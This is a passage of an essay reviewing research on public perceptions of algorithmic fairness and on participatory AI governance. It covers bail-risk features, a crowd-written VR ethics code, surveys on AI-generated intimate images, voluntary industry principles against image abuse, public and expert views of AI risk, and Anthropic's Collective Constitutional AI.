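Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, reported a result that fits less well with the division of labour. They described a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants to 716 people, and told some of them about past injustice in hiring. White participants who read about this injustice judged the algorithm more harshly than those who did not, while participants from racial minorities who read about it judged the algorithm less harshly and trusted it more. Most people in every condition still thought the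 algorithm unfair. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human bias may make an algorithm look objective by comparison. If so, the two groups may still share a moral rule and have drawn different conclusions from the same information. But experts can't count on settling a disagreement by supplying facts if people respond to them in opposite ways.

A formula learned from bail may not apply elsewhere. The bail researchers did not expect their multipliers to hold in other settings. Michele Albach and James Wright later found that people's judgements were mostly consistent across six settings, including loans and child protection. But Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and concluded that perceptions of fairness depend heavily on context. Researchers carried out 23 of those studies in the United States alone.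 None of the 39 had a validated scale for measuring perceived fairness, so some of the variation may come from how researchers asked about it.

### Letting the public choose the features

A court could ask people directly which features to allow, without asking about the features' properties. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues worked out how to build a classifier this way in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, and Redmiles's slides present their method as the next step. They score a set of features by the share of people who think every feature in it is fair. If 90% accept the charge and 90% accept the number of prior offences, the pair scores between 80% and 90%, depending on how many people object to both. Adding a feature can never raise the score. The designer sets a limit on unfairness, the share of people who object to at least one feature, and looks for the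 most accurate classifier within that limit.

The researchers asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers about nine features from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They then trained a classifier on every possible combination of features, 512 in all, with accuracies from about 54% to about 68%. If the designer tolerates no objections, the classifier can use no features and gives every defendant the same prediction. As the limit on objections rises, adding the number of prior offences brings a large gain in accuracy and adding details of the charge brings a small one. The next large gain comes only when the limit reaches 55%, where the search drops some widely accepted features and adds age. A court that wanted a majority to accept every feature would have to give up that gain.

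Giving up accuracy harms defendants who stay in jail although they would not have reoffended, and the victims of those who are released and do reoffend. Respondents were more willing to accept a feature if it made predictions more accurate, so many would presumably want to know how much accuracy would be lost before they voted. The designer still has to choose the limit.

Classifiers that scored well with the public had the added benefit of similar error rates for white and non-white defendants, because the features people accepted had little correlation with race. The researchers warn that this may not happen with other data. The similarity is also partly a result of using so little information. Even a useless classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has equal error rates for all races.

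People may also ban a feature that would help those they want to protect. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in which respondents disliked using race and gender to predict risk before trial. Support rose substantially once respondents learned that including them could lead to better outcomes for minorities. This is one reason the reviewers warn that designing such systems solely by popular opinion "might backfire".

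### When the majority doesn't bear the harm

Even well-informed respondents may outvote the people a system harms, because the average answer in a sample that mirrors the population mostly reflects the majority's view. In *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Plane, Redmiles and colleagues (2017) described a software firm whose job advertisement appeared more often to people of one race. They trained their statistical models on answers from 191 people and tested them on a final sample of 891 who resembled the US population. Respondents objected more when the advertiser targeted a race outright than when the difference arose from people's online behaviour. It made no difference whether a human or an algorithm was responsible. Redmiles also reports that majority groups saw less of a problem when a minority benefited, and that minority groups objected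 more overall.

In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict disagreement about what is fair in bail decisions. They later reworked the paper around a new survey of 329 Americans, which they ran in December 2021. Political views mattered most, although they had made no significant difference in the 2023 paper on COVID-19 apps. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", nearly a full point in total. Conservatives and liberals still ranked the features in almost the same order. Age, education, gender and race made little difference. In the paper's first version, women had objected more than men to using a defendant's gender, but this difference did not appear in the new survey.

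On a seven-point scale, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the fairness of using juvenile felonies about 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They made up only 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had looked for people with relevant experience, so their lower rating for juvenile felonies reduces the overall average by about 0.12 points, too little for readers of the average to notice. The result is tentative because the researchers tested ten characteristics against eight features and did not ask whether people had attended as defendants, relatives or victims.

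An average can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions...*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) combined the judgements of 90 people into one definition of fairness. Most participants said race should not affect the decision a defendant receives. But when they compared pairs of defendants, they thought on average that non-white defendants deserved somewhat more leniency. Liberals gave race considerable weight and conservatives almost none, so the average fits neither group. Yaghini and colleagues do not recommend using average opinion to settle moral dilemmas, and they say such methods should be used only if disadvantaged minorities are properly represented.

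Giving more weight to the people affected would help only if researchers could justify the weights. To give people who had attended a bail hearing half the total weight, researchers would have to count each of them about six times, and the data don't show whether six is too many. Weighting can also have perverse results. In the hiring experiment, giving extra weight to minority participants who had read about past injustice would have made an algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants look more acceptable.

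The designer could avoid weighting the affected groups by giving each one a veto. The limit on unfairness would apply to each group separately, and the designer would drop any feature that most people in any one group reject. This would protect small groups, but victims of crime are also affected, and they may want to keep a feature that defendants would reject. Each veto may also make the predictions less accurate.

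Rights are a better safeguard against harms that the majority has little reason to notice, because they limit what any vote can decide, and they have to come from outside the survey. In the bail study, the two properties closest to discrimination had no significant effect on people's verdicts, so an official who followed the public's formula would barely count harm to a protected group against a feature. Respondents do care about such harm when someone raises it. In the feature-selection study, approval fell sharply when the question stated that a feature would produce more false alarms for one group than another. But a defendant's protection shouldn't depend on how a researcher words the question. Rights also leave many decisions that surveys can inform, since discrimination law allowed all ten of the COMPAS features, including the five that most people thought unfair.

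## Who is asked and who decides in AI governance

Redmiles's work on AI deals with particular harms and products rather than AI governance as a whole. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Elissa M. Redmiles* lists a study of what non-experts think about copyright in AI-generated art, a contribution to a roadmap for recommender systems, and a current focus on intimate images made with AI. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported the closest thing to a general statement, Redmiles's hope that developers will balance technical expertise with people's lived experience, partly to get better at detecting unsafe outputs from generative AI.

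Extending Redmiles's argument to AI rules therefore has to start from her case studies. In most of them, people answered questions or made choices, and someone else decided what to do with the results. The exception is the code of ethics for virtual reality (VR), which the participants wrote themselves.

### A code of ethics written by developers

For *Ethics Emerging* (2018), Adams, Bah, Redmiles and colleagues interviewed ten VR users and ten developers. Most of the developers said, without being asked, that they wanted an agreed code of ethics. The researchers drafted seven principles from the interviews, put them in an online document, and posted the link in 11 developer communities. They told developers they could rewrite the draft completely and offered $2 for a meaningful contribution, but only one person claimed the money.

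The document received 1,053 views. Many viewers were on phones, where editing is awkward, and the researchers estimated that 245 people could easily have made a change. Nineteen people made 29 edits and left 11 comments. They changed six of the seven draft principles and added three, for a total of ten.

One developer noticed that the draft mentioned inclusivity only under social spaces. She added a separate principle, Accessibility for All, about options for people without standard vision, hearing or movement. The next contributor weakened it with a sentence suggesting that inclusion should not come before the product's vision. Two others looked for a compromise, and a fourth deleted that sentence and recommended modular designs that would let disabled users attach extra hardware.

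Adams and colleagues report that contributors reached consensus in every such case, though nobody voted. Five days after the last activity, the researchers accepted the outstanding edits and tidied the text. Consensus here means that none of the 19 contributors changed the wording again. The other 226 potential editors may have agreed, lost interest or never read that far. Still, unlike a questionnaire with fixed answers, the process let participants add principles that the researchers had left out.

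VR users had no part in this first round. Four of the ten users the researchers interviewed described the VR community as exclusive and therefore safe, and one expected to worry more about bullying once the "general public" could afford a headset. In her 2020 slides, Redmiles explains that the researchers "normatively decided" that a small group with such homogeneous, exclusive opinions would not make good first-round participants. In the 2018 paper, Adams and colleagues worry more generally that people may hold consistent ethical views that are bad, so they advise researchers to consider having a panel of experts vet any code of ethics that participants write.

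The researchers left users out because of the opinions they expected to hear. That decision is defensible, because a code meant to keep social spaces safe would have suffered if the people writing it thought safety meant keeping other people out. But a process that includes only people with acceptable opinions can't be evidence that those opinions are right.

Developers may not have been better placed to speak for future users, either. They had products to finish, as the sentence about the product's vision shows, and the researchers recorded nothing about who edited the document. The people with the most at stake were the newcomers whom existing users didn't want and the disabled people the new principle was supposed to help. People can say what would keep them from using a headset without owning one, so the researchers could have recruited both groups directly.

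### Intimate images made with AI

The VR researchers could have found users to consult, but the person most harmed by an AI-generated intimate image may never have used the software that made it. A stranger or a former partner can use a program to turn an ordinary photograph from a social media profile into a sexual one.

In *Violation of my body* (2024), Natalie Grace Brigham, Miranda Wei, Tadayoshi Kohno and Redmiles used 18 versions of a story to ask 315 people in the United States to imagine that somebody had made a deepfake of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more, especially if the images depicted a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought the images out, although victims count viewing as a harm.

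Unlike the respondents in the bail study, these people had to imagine themselves as the person harmed. That makes their tolerance for seeking out images more surprising, though imagining harm is very different from suffering it.

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged images of other people, including partners and celebrities. They too condemned the practice strongly and made distinctions, finding it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and worse to make an image for distribution than for personal use. Many knew little about the technology.

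The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that fights image-based abuse, had been objecting to non-consensual images for over a decade, so campaigners learned nothing new from the surveys about whether these images are wrong. The surveys were more informative about where public disapproval weakens. A victim knows what an image did to her but can't know how many strangers think it is acceptable to search for it. A school or a search company could use the survey findings to decide what to teach or which searches to interrupt.

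It would be perverse to use this finding as a reason to permit private viewing or to give celebrities less protection, since the celebrity hasn't consented either. Descriptive ethics in the philosophers' sense is useful here because it identifies a norm that may need changing, whereas inferring best practice from the average answer would leave that norm in place.

People's experiences added more than their opinions did. Redmiles told Georgetown University that the 52 people interviewed for one of her reports had used 40 different technologies to share and store intimate content. A security team that thought only about dating apps would have missed most of them. Similarly, a program that screens images may recognise nudity, but it can't detect consent from the pixels, whereas the person in the picture knows whether she consented. The hope that lived experience will help to detect unsafe outputs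 is most convincing when read as a claim about facts that affected people know and experts don't. Read this way, it doesn't depend on treating majority preference as a standard.

Even people's experiences need interpreting before anyone can use them to set priorities. According to abstracts listed on Google Research's page *Renee Shelby*, 7.0% of respondents in a 2024 survey of the same three countries said they had been victims of AI-generated image abuse, which includes threats to share an image. Men reported it more often than women, but women reported a wider range of harms and worse emotional and social effects. A regulator who counted victims would direct more help to men than one who considered how badly victims were harmed, and the survey can't show which measure to use.

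### Principles that companies sign

Redmiles also helped write voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse, which their backers announced in September 2024. The principles came from working group discussions rather than a survey. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Network to End Domestic Violence led the group, whose members included technology companies, specialists in gender-based violence, digital rights groups and organisations representing the communities affected.

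The first companies to sign were Aylo, Bumble, Discord, Hugging Face, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, according to NNEDV's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024). Eight civil society organisations also signed, and Redmiles and two other people signed as individuals. By 2025, MIT Technology Review counted ten major platforms among the signatories.

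According to the principles, an image can devastate someone whether it is authentic or fake. Gender Matters' *Addressing Image-Based Sexual Abuse in the Global South* summarises their main themes as consent by design, prevention, mitigation of harm, and transparency. AI companies made separate commitments to the White House (2024) at the same time, including one to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

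This process is closer to co-design than to the surveys, with advocates standing in for victims. Advocates may have seen hundreds of cases, and victims can speak through them without having to describe their own abuse to a room of technology companies. But nobody measured how closely the advocates' priorities matched the victims'.

Gender Matters welcomes the principles but objects that they neglect contexts such as India's. The objection is aimed at this working group, and the opinion surveys don't resolve it, because they covered only the United States and two other rich, mostly English-speaking countries. Even with wider consultation, somebody would have to decide what to do if Indian and American victims wanted incompatible things from the same platform, for instance on how much a person must reveal about herself to get an image removed.

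The principles also bind only those who sign them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) traces nearly 200 "nudifying" programs to open-source face-swapping models that have circulated since 2017. The makers of these programs have little reason to join a working group. The paper is about the limits of technical governance generally, but the same problem applies to these principles, and better consultation wouldn't solve it.

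American voters seem to want more than promises. Tech Policy Press' *Poll*, a 2024 national survey run with YouGov, found that the vast majority thought both individuals and platforms should be held accountable for sexually explicit forgeries. Public opinion did add something here, because it bears on how far a government may go, which companies and advocates can't settle between themselves. The Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse's *Joint statement on preventing and responding to non-consensual intimate image (NCII) abuse* (December 2025), signed by 11 governments, called for platforms to work with national authorities to identify perpetrators for prosecution and to stop them from opening new accounts elsewhere. The signatories include Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

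### Risks that people have not met

Most people can understand a fake nude photograph without knowing how the software works. Many other risks from AI are harder to picture, and the public and the people who build AI have different expectations about them. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

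In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 330 members of the American public with those of 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many benefits and talked about regulation. Among the influential people, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires were closer to public opinion than the rest.

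This evidence of a gap is weaker than it looks. The public answered questions on a website built for the study, while the views of influential people came from magazine interviews about their own work. People can also both fear losing control and want regulation, since regulation is a possible remedy. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people stress regulation to draw attention away from making money, but these interviews can't establish a motive.

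Women and people of colour on the *Time* list often disagreed with women and people of colour in the public sample. So a company that appoints a demographically varied board of prominent people can't assume that it has heard from the groups they belong to.

Neither comparison shows who is right. Experts may expect more benefit because they know more, or because their careers depend on AI. A poll can help show how much risk of losing control of an AI system people would accept for faster medical research, but it can't establish whether developers will lose control. AI affects everyone, including people in countries whose governments have no say over the companies, so a representative American sample leaves out most of the people affected.

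The objection from competence is that people can't sensibly weigh risks they don't know about. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, although they were writing about AI literacy, not Redmiles. They showed 960 Americans scenarios involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked which kind each scenario illustrated.

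Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts. They often missed failures that begin earlier, in decisions about design and release, for example when a developer collects data improperly. If a government ranked AI risks by how often the public mentioned them, it would probably neglect the decisions that companies make out of public view.

But participants also identified many different risks once they had a concrete situation to think about. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier research that had found the public aware of only a narrow set. People may therefore be more competent than their answers to general questions about "AI risk" suggest. Researchers can also tell them about a hidden design choice before asking whether it is acceptable. This reply doesn't work for risks that even experts don't understand well enough to explain.

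It also gives a good deal of influence to whoever writes the scenarios. Li and colleagues left out the resources that AI consumes, because that problem doesn't usually appear in a single conversation with a chatbot. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who cared mainly about AI's use of electricity or water had no scenario that covered it.

Answers can also shift with the wording. Li and colleagues invented a product, Waso, partly because naming a real one such as ChatGPT might have biased people. The studies of intimate images make some use of this effect by changing one detail of a story at a time. If people judge an image of a partner more harshly than one of a celebrity, the researchers learn that people care about who is shown. But a rule-maker who wants a single figure for public support still has to choose which version of the story to use.

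If Waso suggests a recipe with almonds, the friend with the nut allergy ends up in hospital. He isn't a user, so a company that learns only from its customers won't hear from him. OpenAI's published rules for its models had a similar gap in 2024, when the company was considering whether to allow sexual content. Brigham (2024) notes in *Measuring and mitigating harms at the intersections of generative AI* that OpenAI wanted to understand "user and societal expectations". Users want to know what they may generate, and most people in society will never appear in the images. Neither group usefully represents the people depicted, so a company would have to seek them out separately.

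### Who keeps the decision

AI developers have begun to go beyond questionnaires. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles they favoured. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the written constitution it used to train its Claude 3 models.

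That is a real but small change to the rules of a widely used product. As with the VR code, open participation brought in a concern about disability that the organisers had given too little attention. But the VR contributors could edit the text themselves, while Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt. Anthropic's participants also had no say in whether the company should build more powerful models.

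Consulting people can thus leave them with no more power than before. Redmiles has raised this objection against her own field, security and privacy. She wants researchers to ask whose interests they put first, and to stop relying on user studies as the only way to include people who aren't experts. She also wants people who have lived with insecurity to help build systems, and researchers to be willing to ask whether a system should exist at all. Several of her own studies fall short of that standard, since respondents to the contact-tracing surveys couldn't decide whether a state should have an app and the bail respondents couldn't abolish the algorithm.

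She replies that researchers who refuse to deal with powerful institutions may lose access to data and funding, and with them any influence over what gets built. The principles on image abuse show both the benefit and the drawback of working with companies. Meta and Microsoft took part in the discussions, but the principles they signed were voluntary. Mary Anne Franks, the president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, said when the principles came out that the real test would be whether companies put effective preventive measures in place. The survey on intimate images involves a similar trade-off. According to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, the project behind it is a collaboration between three Australian universities and Google's Trust & Safety research team, so a company that new rules might bind helped to produce evidence about what the public wants.

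A more recent project, which Google Research lists for 2026, gives affected people control over more of the process. Anna Kawakami and colleagues held eight workshops in which 19 staff of a school social work organisation discussed which tasks a language model should help with and what good help would look like. The staff then built a test of how well a model challenges their own assumptions, and it distinguished between six leading models.

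This comes close to what Redmiles hopes for, with professional and lived experience determining what counts as a good output. But social workers, rather than the pupils and families they serve, wrote the test, which repeats a choice the VR researchers made. The test will affect which model the workers use only if their employer agrees to follow the results.
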